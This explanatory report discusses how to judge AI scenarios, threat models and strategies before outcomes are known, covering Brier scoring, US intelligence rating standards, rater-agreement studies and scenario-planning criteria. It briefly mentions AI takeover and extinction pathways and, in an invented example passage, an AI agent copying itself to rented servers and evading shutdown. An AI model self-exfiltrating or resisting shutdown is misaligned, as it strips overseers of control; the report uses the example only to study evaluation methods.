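# Judging AI scenarios, threat models and strategies before their outcomes are known

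## Why AI scenarios, threat models and strategies are hard to check

Research groups, governments and artificial intelligence (AI) companies publish a lot about how advanced AI may affect the world, much of it about future years, and people already act on it. Departments across the UK government have tested policies against a set of AI scenarios that the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) developed in 2023, and in June 2026 the office published an updated set, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The usual way to judge such work is to wait and see whether it comes true, but that is either too slow or impossible here.

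### Three kinds of document

A *scenario* is a description of how future events might unfold. Its writers present it as possible or likely, but don't always mean it as a forecast. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives a dated account of events from unreliable AI assistants in mid-2025 to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) around the end of 2027, with two alternative endings.

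A *threat model* describes who or what could cause a specific harm, by which steps, and under which conditions. For example, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a chain of events that starts with a hazardous use or behaviour of AI, continues through large-scale spread and failed intervention, and ends in a catastrophe from which humanity does not recover.

A *strategy document* recommends actions and gives reasons to expect them to work. For example, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040* in July 2026. *AI 2040* recommends a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public.

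Scenarios, threat models and strategies overlap. *AI 2040*, for example, is a strategy told as a scenario. It still helps to ask what each work was meant to do. Kokotajlo and colleagues state that their goal in *AI 2027* was predictive accuracy, so missed dates count against it. The AI Futures Project calls its later plan, *AI 2040*, a recommendation, and GO-Science says that its five futures are not predictions, so a missed date is much weaker evidence against either of those.

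### Why events will not settle it

The obvious difficulty is that the outcomes lie in the future. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted and human researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody has a track record of predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Its arrival is a one-time event, and when they wrote in early 2026, no forecast of it had resolved, that is, been settled under rules fixed beforehand.

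They add that a good record on nearer questions helps less than one would hope, because skill at short, well-specified questions may not carry over to long, fuzzy ones. Todd (2026) found something close to this in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, the people with top records in past forecasting tournaments, had underestimated that progress the most, along with the general public.

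Some parts of a long scenario can be checked early. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put progress on the scenario's quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later at about 75%. But the early parts are also closest to what the authors could already see when they wrote. A government reading *AI 2027* most wants to know whether it is realistic that AI takes over AI research, as happens near the end of the story.

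Many of the claims are also conditional. The AI Futures Project predicts what would happen if governments carried out its plan, though it does not expect them to. If the United States and China never sign the deal that the story places in 2029, those predictions cannot be tested. If they sign a weaker deal, people could disagree indefinitely about whether the predictions applied. Even if they adopted the whole plan, nobody could directly check the claims about what it had prevented, such as the story's claim that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not intervened.

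Threat models have a similar problem. Sienicki and Sienicki say that their arguments about autonomous or power-seeking systems hold only if such systems come to exist, and they do not estimate a probability of extinction. If a threat model claims only that something could happen, another year without it does not refute the claim. A real incident would not settle much either, because, as they stress, evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway. If an AI system escaped its operators' control for a week, that would confirm one step but leave the others as uncertain as before.

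Forecasts are hard to check when their authors try to prevent what they predict. The AI Futures Project says that the race it described in *AI 2027* ends in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and it wrote *AI 2040* to persuade people to prevent that. If the project succeeds, its earlier forecast won't come true, but this won't count against the forecast, because nobody will know what would have happened otherwise.

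Forecasts can also help make themselves come true. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up the development the forecasters expected. Their example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. The chip industry adopted it as a roadmap, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". When a forecast is accurate partly because it influenced the outcome, its accuracy is weaker evidence that the forecaster understood the subject.

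Vague wording also makes these works hard to check. Sarma and colleagues report that in one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for full automation of labour was 2116. With 69 years between the two, a forecast of "human-level AI" by mid-century is hard to judge unless it defines the term. Kokotajlo and colleagues complain that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague". Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, similarly complains that rival AI strategies stay abstract enough to fit many possible futures, which hides their trade-offs and any contradictions. Larsen co-authored *AI 2040* and so has a competing plan to promote, but the complaint seems fair. GO-Science, for example, says that the real future will include elements of each of its five scenarios, which would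 be true of almost any outcome in 2030.

Each added date or number makes a scenario easier to check but less likely to be right as a whole, so a detailed scenario is almost bound to be wrong somewhere. How much an error counts against a scenario depends on what its authors claimed. *The future of AI* (2025), from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), offers five scenarios as varied starting points for planning. In one of them, "Plateau", AI progress has largely stalled by late 2026. Progress did not stall, but given the purpose of the scenarios, this doesn't count against the set as a whole. That is a legitimate way to use scenarios, but it is hard to name anything that could have happened in 2026 that would have counted against the set.

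Even a dated, unconditional and precisely worded claim is hard to check if it is a probability, because history runs only once. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a co-author of the scenario, suggested reading *AI 2027* as an 80th-percentile fast case, which gives roughly one chance in five to things moving at least that quickly. Superintelligence arriving in 2033 would be consistent with that estimate, but so would its arrival on the scenario's schedule, so neither result would show that one in five was the right number.

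Probabilistic forecasts can be checked for *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, but this takes many forecasts. Asking more questions about AI helps less than their number suggests, because the answers are correlated. The forecasters Todd scored mostly erred in the same direction over the same 18 months, so their errors are closer to one observation than to dozens.

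Intelligence analysts have long argued about whether the accuracy of their estimates can be measured. Sherman Kent, an early theorist of intelligence analysis, thought it almost impossible. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman's *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (2018) lists the usual reasons: estimates are probabilistic, so none is ever plainly right or wrong; every question is unique; there is no rigorous way to score estimates; and any method would be expensive and would force analysts to state numbers. Marcoci and colleagues find Friedman and Zeckhauser's reply convincing, which is that agencies can overcome these obstacles at least in part. That reply works best for questions that resolve within a few years and do not depend on an unsigned treaty.

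### Process, outcome and luck

Two people each buy a used car. One pays a mechanic to inspect it first, and the other buys it because they like the colour. Either car may turn out well or badly, so there are four combinations of buyer and outcome.

| | The car runs for years | The car soon breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer had it inspected | Good process, good outcome | Good process, bad outcome (bad luck) |
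| Buyer liked the colour | Bad process, good outcome (good luck) | Bad process, bad outcome |

Someone who sees only the outcome of a decision has to guess how good the decision was. Suppose that one in ten inspected cars breaks down within a year, against three in ten of the others. A breakdown then triples the odds that the buyer skipped the inspection, while a year without one raises the odds that the buyer had the car inspected by a factor of only about 1.3. In this example, a single success hardly distinguishes the careful buyer from the careless one, even though the careless one runs three times the risk.

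The same caution applies to forecasters. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, published a forecast called *What 2026 Looks Like*. More than a year before ChatGPT, it anticipated chain-of-thought reasoning (models that write out intermediate steps), American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Several separate correct predictions are better evidence than one, and chance probably doesn't explain them all. But this is one document, and people looked back at it partly because it had done well. Luck also played a part, according to the Astral Codex Ten post, which says the team has "no illusions that we'll get as lucky as last time".

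*Outcome scoring* compares a judgment with what happened. A *process criterion* is a standard for how someone reached or argued the judgment, such as whether the authors listed their assumptions, considered an alternative explanation, and said how sure they were. Readers can apply process criteria before events occur, and for AI documents these are often the only criteria available. But they help identify accurate judgments only if judgments that meet them turn out to be right more often. Checking that requires outcome scores, just as checking whether a mechanic's inspections work requires counting breakdowns.

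### The Brier score

The standard tool for that kind of counting in forecasting is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 75% chance scores (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625 if it happens and 0.75² = 0.5625 if it does not. Researchers average these scores over many questions.

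Some published forecasting studies use another version, which adds up the squared gaps for both possible answers. A 75% chance that the event happens implies a 25% chance that it does not, so the same successful forecast scores (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.125. For yes-or-no questions this version always doubles the score, so it runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. Always answering 50% scores 0.25 on the shorter scale and 0.5 on the longer one, so an average of 0.3 is worse than that in a study using the shorter scale and clearly better in a study using the longer one.

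Squaring the error encourages forecasters to report the probability they believe. If the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score on the shorter scale is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². This is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so exaggerating or hedging makes it worse. Even a forecaster who reports the true chance should not expect a score of zero. If that chance is 75%, the expected score is 0.1875. One time in four the event doesn't happen and the forecaster scores 0.5625, which is worse than the 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. Scores therefore have to be averaged over many questions to reduce the effect of luck.

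Most AI scenarios and threat models come without a probability to put into this formula. GO-Science placed the likelihood of its scenarios outside the scope of its work, and Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability either.

### What a quality standard takes for granted

If raters grade process instead, their grades need to be reliable and valid. *Reliability* is the extent to which different raters give the same work the same score. Researchers often report it as an intraclass correlation, which runs from 0 (raters agree no better than chance) to 1 (they agree completely). *Validity* is the extent to which the score measures what it is supposed to measure. The number of footnotes in a strategy document is a highly reliable measure, since any two people who count carefully will agree, but it is probably a poor measure of whether the strategy would work. For documents about the future, the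 most important kind of validity is *predictive validity*, which is how strongly scores given now are associated with accuracy measured later.

Poor reliability also limits validity. In standard measurement theory, a score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. If raters' scores have a reliability of 0.25, their correlation with later accuracy can be at most 0.5.

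Marcoci and colleagues were writing about Intelligence Community Directive 203, the standards that American intelligence agencies adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons. They identify three assumptions behind the idea that such standards improve analysis:

1. Raters can apply the standards consistently.
2. A high score on the standards is a sign of good reasoning.
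3. Analysts who reason well are right more often.

The three assumptions in the list also apply outside espionage. Anyone who trusts an AI scenario more because it scored well on a checklist is relying on all of them. Each can fail while the others hold. Raters might agree perfectly when using a checklist that rewards tidy prose, or they might reward excellent reasoning about a subject in which excellent reasoners do no better than anyone else.

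Even when each assumption has moderate support, the whole argument may have little. Suppose checklist scores correlate at 0.6 with quality of reasoning, which correlates at 0.6 with accuracy. If scores and accuracy are connected only through reasoning, they correlate at 0.36. If other things also connect them, the correlation could be anywhere from −0.28 to 1. To know how well scores predict accuracy, someone has to measure that correlation directly.

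Marcoci and colleagues tested the first two assumptions and left the link to accuracy for later work. They quote the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who described the agencies' reliance on that link as "a massive institutional bet". Testing the link requires known outcomes, which AI scenarios and strategies mostly lack, so the evidence has to come from other subjects where outcomes are known. The doubt that Sarma and colleagues raised about forecasters then applies here too, because what holds for short, well-defined questions may not hold for long, fuzzy ones.

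## Rating the reasoning: US intelligence standards and how far raters agree

The American intelligence standards are public, so anyone can apply them to an AI threat model. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, sets them out in Intelligence Community Directive 203. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), has five general standards. Under the first four, analysts must be objective, keep their work free of political considerations, deliver it in time to be useful and draw on all available sources. Under the fifth, they must meet nine "tradecraft" standards on matters such as sourcing, uncertainty and logic. Evaluators score analysts' work against these nine.

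The rule about politics bars analysts from shaping an assessment to advocate a policy. This excludes strategy documents such as *AI 2040*, whose purpose is to advocate one. The tradecraft standards fit threat models and scenarios better, though readers can still apply them to the factual claims in a strategy.

### The rating scale

Evaluators score reports using a 26-page guide called the Rating Scale, because Directive 203 has no scoring instructions. ODNI has not released the guide to the public, but the philosopher Tim van Gelder, of the University of Melbourne's Hunt Lab, which studies intelligence analysis, has described how it works. For eight of the nine standards, raters choose between poor (0), fair (1), good (2) and excellent (3). For the accuracy standard, they choose between "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", which have no numerical scores. Two raters assess each report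 and agree on their ratings, and a third checks the result. Raters also write comments to explain each rating.

Bishop (2024), in *Benchmarking Best Practices*, reports that ODNI grades a sample of each agency's reports and publishes exemplary ones every year. ODNI has also handed out tens of thousands of laminated cards listing the standards, so analysts know what the raters will look for. The agencies must also run their own evaluation programmes.

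The Rating Scale has no rule for combining ratings into a total. If raters add up their ratings on the eight numbered standards, the maximum is 24.

### An invented threat model, scored

Here is an invented passage from an AI threat model:

> (1) By 2029 an AI agent will probably copy itself out of its developer's data centre and run on rented servers without permission. (2) Security experts have warned about this for years. (3) Because such agents can already write software, we have high confidence that the agent is likely to evade shutdown for at least a month. (4) A cloud provider's billing checks might catch it first, but this is unlikely. (5) Providers should verify the identity of every customer who rents more than 1,000 chips.

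The table gives one rater's possible scores, using the one-word names that Bishop lists for the standards.

| Standard | What the authors of an AI threat model should do | The invented passage | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Name the tests, incidents or experts behind each main claim and explain how reliable they are | "Security experts", with no names, dates or evidence | Poor (0) |
| Uncertainty | Give a likelihood for each main event, with reasons, and name signs that would change it | Likelihoods without reasons | Fair (1) |
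| Distinguishing | Separate evidence from assumptions and conclusions, and explain what follows if an assumption is wrong | An unstated assumption that an agent able to write software is also able to hide | Poor (0) |
| Alternatives | Assess other ways events could go, including ones without the harm | One alternative, with no reason for thinking it unlikely | Fair (1) |
| Relevance | Explain what the threat means for the people who would have to act | A specific measure for a specific group | Good (2) |
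| Logic | Put the main message first, support each step and deal with contrary evidence | A clear main message, but a big jump from writing software to surviving for a month | Fair (1) |
| Consistency | Explain how the judgment differs from earlier ones, or state that it is the first | Nothing | Poor (0) |
| Accuracy | Commit to judgments clear enough to check later | A named event with a date and no conditions attached | Unconditioned |
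| Visual | Include a chart or diagram where it would help | None | Poor (0) |

The total is 5 out of 24, but another careful rater could easily reach a different one. For example, they might decide that a five-sentence passage doesn't need a diagram, or rate the alternative in sentence 4 "poor" because it is dismissed so quickly.

Two of the passage's faults are in how it words probabilities. ODNI ties each approved term to a range, so "probably" means 55–80% and "unlikely" means 20–45%. The terms come in two sets, and authors who mix the sets, as this passage does, must add a note that the words mean the same thing. Sentence 3 also combines a confidence level with a likelihood, which the directive forbids because readers confuse the two. These rules are fussy, but the fixed ranges are useful in AI documents. Readers who know the range for "probably" can later work out a range of Brier scores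 for the claim, which they can't do with "could".

The authors could also raise their score without improving the argument. They could name two experts and describe their qualifications, label the link between writing software and hiding as an assumption, and state that this was their first assessment of the topic. If the ratings for sourcing, distinguishing and consistency then rose from poor to good, the total would go from 5 to 11, but the authors would have no more reason than before to think that an agent could evade shutdown for a month.

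ODNI wants analysts to make the most accurate judgments that the available information allows, and not to avoid difficult ones for fear of being wrong. But raters usually can't know how events will turn out, so they can only grade whether the authors made a definite judgment. None of the three labels means "right" or "wrong", so the invented passage rates well on accuracy even if no agent ever escapes.

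### How far fifteen raters agreed

Van Gelder's SWARM project, funded by the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, tested how consistently people apply the scale. In its main study of agreement, published in 2019, 15 raters with postgraduate training in the humanities and experience marking essays scored 64 reports about four fictional intelligence problems. The researchers dropped the standard on consistency because a fictional problem has no earlier reports to compare with.

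The raters first had two hours of training. They read the scale, scored practice reports in groups of three, and discussed their differences until they agreed on how to interpret the criteria. Then, over four working days, each rater scored all 64 reports in random order without discussing them.

The intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.366, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.268 to 0.495. This means that about 37% of the variation in scores came from differences between the reports, and the rest came from the raters and from noise. By a common convention, a value below 0.40 is poor, 0.60 or more is good, and 0.75 or more is excellent. The correlation rose to 0.608 when the scores of three raters were averaged, and to 0.897 with all fifteen.

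Averaged ratings agree better than single ratings because the raters' individual errors partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts that if one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* similar raters has reliability *k*·*r* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·*r*). For three raters and *r* = 0.366, that gives (3 × 0.366) / (1 + 2 × 0.366), or about 0.63.

| Number of raters | Formula, starting from 0.366 | Measured |
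|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.498 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.608 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.768 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.897 |

The match at fifteen raters doesn't independently confirm the formula, because the researchers calculated the single-rater figure from the same fifteen sets of scores. The smaller groups are a better test, and their measured reliability falls slightly short of the prediction. This is probably because the researchers averaged over every possible group of each size, and a badly matched group loses more reliability than a well matched group gains.

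Under the square-root limit on validity, one rater's scores could correlate with later accuracy at no more than about 0.60, and the average of three raters' scores at no more than about 0.78. So a single reviewer's grade for an AI scenario is weak evidence about the scenario, even if the grading criteria are excellent. With three reviewers, disagreement between them matters less than whether the criteria measure the right thing.

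When the researchers left out the standard on visual information, reliability for three raters rose from 0.608 to 0.759, almost the same as for six raters using the full scale. The raters had no clear way to apply that standard, and it had little to do with good reasoning on these problems. Anyone designing a checklist for AI scenarios could similarly test it on a few documents first and delete the items that raters can't agree on.

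The researchers also checked whether reports rated highly on one criterion tended to be rated highly on the others. The usual measure of this, Cronbach's alpha, was 0.606, which is mediocre. The visual and accuracy criteria fitted worst, and without them alpha rose to 0.71. The accuracy criterion measures how clearly a report commits to its judgments, so its poor fit suggests that arguing carefully and committing to a clear answer are fairly separate habits. It doesn't show that well-reasoned reports are less often right.

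After the scoring, the raters complained that they couldn't find the boundary between "fair" and "good", and that the scale rewarded headings and labels whether or not the content under them was any good. One rater described a report that scored very well without answering the question. Another noted that authors who explained a probability badly lost more marks than authors who gave no explanation, which gave authors an incentive to leave explanations out.

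The fictional problems were also easier to judge than a real AI threat model would be, because they came with all the information needed to solve them. To judge whether a threat model handles alternatives well, a rater has to know what the alternatives are. Van Gelder points out that the rater can then have as much work to do as the author.

### Agreement with experts

Raters might agree with each other and still be wrong about which reports are well reasoned. Marcoci and colleagues (2018) therefore compared novices' scores with the ratings of experts who knew the problems well. In the first experiment, 41 postgraduates had about half an hour to read the scale, then scored 27 reports, with three raters for each. Agreement among the raters was 0.294, and the correlation between their scores and the experts' ratings was 0.293.

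For the second experiment, Marcoci and colleagues recruited 36 other postgraduates and gave them 45 minutes of practice, in which groups of two or three agreed on how to score a sample report. Agreement rose to 0.612 and the correlation with the experts to 0.614. The researchers concluded that even brief training made a substantial difference.

Practising together probably helps, but this comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The 95% confidence interval for agreement ran from −0.33 to 0.65 without the practice and from −0.10 to 0.89 with it, so the two overlap heavily. The researchers also chose the 13 reports in the second experiment because raters had disagreed about them most in the first. Extreme results tend to be less extreme the second time, so agreement would probably have improved somewhat without any training. The people who practised together also then scored the same report.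 If one group became lenient during practice and another strict, the analysis would have counted this as a difference between the reports, which would have made agreement look better than it was.

The experts' ratings are also an imperfect standard. The experts were members of the SWARM team, and van Gelder acknowledges that the study assumed their expertise. They agreed well with each other (0.794 for three raters), but they were very familiar with the problems, and someone who knows the answer may well rate an argument higher for reaching it. Nobody knows the answers in AI forecasting, so experts may agree less when they rate AI threat models.

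Longer calibration can produce more agreement. Manger and van der Weide (2025), in *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, compared ratings on this scale with the accuracy of Dutch trainee analysts' forecasts. Their two raters scored five reports, discussed their differences, rewrote the instructions, scored ten more reports and revised the instructions again. On a final ten reports they reached 0.84 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect. Ten reports is a small sample, and the raters then divided the remaining reports between them, so most reports had only one rater. Two people who have worked together that closely may also agree on an interpretation that other raters wouldn't share.

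### Totals, critics and the floor

Van Gelder's most important objection is that adding up the ratings makes every standard equally important and none of them essential. A report rated "poor" on logic and "excellent" on everything else would score 21 out of 24. Multiplying the ratings would give that report zero, but it would also give zero to a flawless report without charts.

Mark Burgman, a co-author of the 2018 study, has argued for rules instead. For example, a report might need excellent logic, and at least "good" on everything else, to count as excellent overall. Marcoci and colleagues tried a rule-based total with five levels, which puts any report with poor sourcing, such as the invented passage, in the lowest. But the results depend on the choice of rules. In the experiment without practice, agreement was 0.294 with simple addition and zero with the rules.

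Other critics doubt that the standards improve analysis much. According to Manger and van der Weide, the intelligence scholar John Gentry sees some benefit for new and weak analysts but thinks the standards give experienced ones no guidance. They add that Gentry has no meaningful empirical evidence for this. Some critics also say the standards are common sense that analysts already followed. The 2018 study is at least slight evidence against that, because educated readers applying common sense should agree more than its untrained raters did.

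Hunt Lab's *Expert Panel Synthesis (WIP)* collects anonymous statements from specialists. One participant called directives like this one "simplistic and counterproductive". Another thought standards "set the minimum", while rigour should aim for excellence.

The usual defence accepts that last point. Bishop writes that the standards raise "the collective floor, if not the shared ceiling", and he reports that analytic rigour has steadily improved since ODNI introduced them. But the evidence for this is evaluators' scores on the same scale, and analysts who wear the criteria on a card around their necks would probably score better over time whether or not their reasoning improved. Marcoci and colleagues argue more modestly that reforms like this can bring only marginal improvements, and that this one has done so.

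The standards would still be useful as a minimum for AI documents, because raters could use them to identify a threat model that had no sources, ignored every alternative or never stated how likely anything was. They would be much less useful for choosing between two careful scenarios, because reliability falls when documents are similar in quality. If a set of AI scenarios varied half as much in quality as the 64 reports did, as measured by the standard deviation, and raters made errors of the same size, the reliability of one rater would fall from 0.366 to about 0.13, and that of three raters to about 0.30. The scale is therefore least dependable for ranking the best work, which governments are most likely to consult.

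### Looking for flaws instead

van Gelder (2019), in *What might an alternative to the ODNI Rating Scale be like*, describes a different approach that his colleague Ashley Barnett proposed. Instead of awarding points for virtues, raters look for specific flaws, such as misjudging how reliable a source is. They describe each flaw, say where it occurs and estimate how serious it is. The grade depends on the number and severity of the flaws, and one fatal flaw is enough for "poor". A rater could dispose of the invented passage in a minute by pointing to sentence 3, where the authors infer that an agent can hide from the fact that it can write software. Adding headings and labels would not rescue it.

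This approach should be quicker, and it gives authors a list of things to fix. But raters still have to agree on what counts as fatal, which may be no easier than agreeing on what counts as "good". They also need to know the subject well to notice that a threat model has left something out. A randomised comparison could test whether the approach works better, and Hunt Lab designed one. In its *Evaluating Reasoning in Intelligence Analysis*, participants are randomly assigned to train in one of two evaluation methods, then judge 18 fictional reports and briefings that a panel of experts has already assessed.

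Raters can also choose between pieces of reasoning instead of giving each one a mark, a method Marcoci, Webb and colleagues study in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*. Raters then don't have to decide where "fair" ends and "good" begins. The drawback is the number of comparisons, since 64 reports make 2,016 possible pairs. Comparisons also show only which document is better, so both AI threat models in a pair could be bad.

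The lab also produced a general account of rigour, known as LOTSA, in which rigorous analysis is logical, objective, thorough, stringent and acute. *Improving Analytic Rigour in Intelligence* (2021) reproduces part of the definition, in which "logical" means following the principles of good reasoning and avoiding fallacies, and "objective" means free from the influence of values, desires and interests. LOTSA is mainly a definition, though it is sometimes treated as a rival to the official scale. Manger and van der Weide considered it for their study but chose the official standards because few people had used LOTSA to measure anything. Its idea of objectivity would also be hard to apply to a finished document such as an AI scenario, because a reader can see whether it lists its sources but not whether its writers wanted the conclusion to be true.

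### Language models as raters

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts that averaging more raters gives more reliable ratings, but it assumes that the raters make separate errors. It doesn't justify averaging a hundred ratings from one language model, because those runs are likely to share the same errors. The ratings can be almost identical across runs and still differ from those of every human rater. For example, if the model is too generous to confident prose, its average will be too generous as well.

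A more useful test is whether the model would be a worthwhile member of a human panel. The single-rater reliability in the 2019 study was 0.366, which implies that one trained person's scores should correlate at about 0.57 with the average of the other fourteen. The true correlation is probably a little higher, because the study's reliability measure counted consistent strictness or leniency as disagreement, and a correlation ignores it. A model that reached about 0.6 on the same reports would therefore be doing roughly as well as one of the human raters. Before being used to rate AI threat models, it would have to pass the same test on them, with people who know the subject on the panel.

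Even a model that passed would be easier to game than people, because an author can run a draft through it fifty times in an afternoon and keep whichever edits raise the score. The easiest edits are the kind that raised the invented passage's score from 5 to 11.

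## What foresight research asks of a scenario

Scenario planners, who work mainly for companies, governments and climate researchers, need different criteria from intelligence raters, who grade reports that commit to a judgment, because planners usually write several futures and commit to none of them. Spaniol and Rowland's *Defining scenario* (2018) defines a scenario as a plausible story about the future, shaped by outside forces, that belongs to a set of comparably different stories. By that definition, Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* is not a scenario, because it follows a single path.

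### Six criteria and how to check them

Planners do not agree on a list of criteria for judging scenarios. Kosow notes in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios* (2015) that lists have circulated for decades, often with weak definitions. In *Measuring the Quality of Scenarios Generated using the Simple Scenarios Technique*, Önkal and Dhami rate scenarios on completeness, plausibility, relevance, coherence and transparency. Other researchers use slightly different sets, but six criteria come up often.

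| Criterion | What it means | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Each step could happen, for reasons a reader can follow | Ask outside experts to look for a step that could not happen |
| Internal consistency | The parts of the story could all be true together | Compare the developments in the story pair by pair |
| Difference | The stories in the set lead to different situations | Answer the same questions for each story and count the answers that differ |
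| Relevance | The story bears on a decision that someone has to make | Name the decision and ask whether the story could change it |
| Challenge | The story contradicts something its readers take for granted | Write down the readers' assumptions first, then mark the ones the story breaks |
| Openness about method | Outsiders can see how the authors arrived at the story | Try to retrace the steps from the published account |

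Planners cannot yet compare a scenario set in 2035 with what happens, so they check it for contradictions. In consistency analysis, they judge whether two developments could coexist. In cross-impact balance analysis, they also judge which developments promote or hinder others. For example, a strict AI treaty could coexist for a while with an escalating race between the United States and China, but the race would put pressure on the treaty, so the scenario would need an explanation of what kept the treaty in place.

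These checks find problems that careful authors miss. Kosow describes how two researchers reconstructed the storylines that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) used for its emissions scenarios. The storylines varied widely in internal consistency, and the set left out several fully consistent scenarios. But consistency is only a minimum requirement, since a fairy tale can be perfectly consistent. It also seems to be the easiest criterion to meet. In *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility*, an experiment with a technique that intelligence analysts use, participants' scenarios were more likely to rate highly on coherence than on any other criterion.

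It is harder to make scenarios differ from one another. The participants in that experiment wrote three scenarios on average, typically a baseline, a best case and a worst case. Such scenarios often differ only in how well things go, so writing them can leave people's view of what drives events unchanged. Writing more scenarios does not solve this by itself. One set for American universities in 2020 had 15 scenarios for the autumn term, and many overlapped.

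Checking whether a scenario challenges its readers requires knowing what they already think. Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, use the term "ghost scenario" for the future that an organisation's current strategy is implicitly based on. At Fazer, a Finnish food company, planners interviewed senior managers and listed 15 such assumptions. The managers had thought about climate change mainly as a reason to cut emissions, so the planners wrote a scenario in which it badly damaged the crops that Fazer buys. The same exercise would work for a ministry that reads AI scenarios. Its ghost scenario might be that AI will help officials write faster without changing how many officials the ministry needs.

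Kosow calls openness about method "traceability". It matters most to people who had no part in writing a scenario, because it lets them decide whether to use that scenario. A full account includes guesses, mistakes and changes of direction, which authors seldom publish. Quantitative work can also lack traceability. A study Kosow cites found that even publicly available computer models rested on hundreds of assumptions, many of which the modellers had never written down.

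### Plausible or probable

Ramirez and Lang run scenario planning at Oxford's Saïd Business School, where the rule is that "a good scenario is plausible, not probable". They use scenarios when they think nobody can judge how likely the outcomes are, so any number would be made up. They also want managers to imagine what could happen, and a manager who sees one story given a 50% chance and another 5% may well plan for the likelier one and ignore the other.

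Forecasters object that people with limited money and time have to know how likely things are. *The problems with climate scenarios, and how to fix them* argues that policymakers and investors need to know both what can happen and how likely it is, and that current climate scenarios cover only what can happen. A government that can afford either better security at AI companies or retraining for displaced workers can't choose sensibly between them if it knows only that theft of AI models and mass unemployment are both plausible.

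Calling a scenario plausible also implicitly judges its probability. Planners who drop a scenario as implausible have decided that it is too unlikely to consider, and because they don't say how unlikely, nobody can check whether they were right.

The disagreement depends on whether probabilities for distant, unprecedented events are informative. If events that forecasters rate at 40% for 2035 happen no more often than those they rate at 10%, leaving the numbers out would lose no information. Forecasters' success on short-term questions does not settle this. *Adapting scenario planning to create an expectation for surprises* (2025) proposes going beyond both probability and plausibility by changing scenario planning so that planners expect to be surprised, and reports that the change worked in a controlled experiment.

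### Ten steps at 80%

Arithmetic explains part of the planners' reluctance. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is the product of the ten:

0.8 × 0.8 × … × 0.8 = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

If each step in a ten-step story has an 80% chance of happening, given the steps before it, the whole story has a chance of about 11%. With twenty such steps, the chance would be about 1%. For a ten-step story to have an even chance, each step would need to be about 93% likely.

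The story can still be the most likely of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths that are possible if each step either happens or doesn't. If each step has an 80% chance whatever happened before, every path with exactly one departure from the story has a probability of 0.8⁹ × 0.2, or about 2.7%. The story is four times as likely as any of those paths, but it has an 89% chance of getting at least one step wrong. The most likely number of wrong steps is two, so even a perfectly informed author should expect to get only about eight out of ten right. Similarly, Kokotajlo and colleagues set *AI 2027* in the year they thought most likely, although their median was later.

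This makes it pointless to score a whole story as one forecast. On the Brier scale that runs from 0 to 1, where lower is better, an author who correctly gave the story an 11% chance would expect a score of 0.096, and someone who called it impossible would expect 0.107. Telling the two apart would take many stories. If a critic treats the story as a prediction made with certainty, the critic will judge even a perfectly informed author wrong about nine times in ten.

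Despite this arithmetic, planners still have reason to give some probabilities. A broad event such as "AI progress stalls before 2030" covers an enormous number of detailed stories, so its probability can be large enough to matter. Planners could assign a probability to the broad event and use the story to explain how it might happen.

### Rating 213 Covid-19 scenarios

In the first half of 2020, consultancies, think tanks and public bodies published hundreds of scenarios about the pandemic. Crawford and Wright (2022), in *The value of mass-produced COVID-19 scenarios*, collected as many as they could find and kept 213, from 43 publications. They judged the process by whether affected people took part and whether the writers used a structured method and revised the scenarios as events unfolded. They judged the content by whether the writers offered several scenarios, connected different causes,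 included the self-interested behaviour of powerful people, and spelled out what readers could do.

Two raters who did not know the researchers' hypotheses coded every scenario separately, then met over several rounds until they agreed on everything. Crawford and Wright give no figure for the raters' agreement before those meetings, so readers can't tell how much the results depend on these two people.

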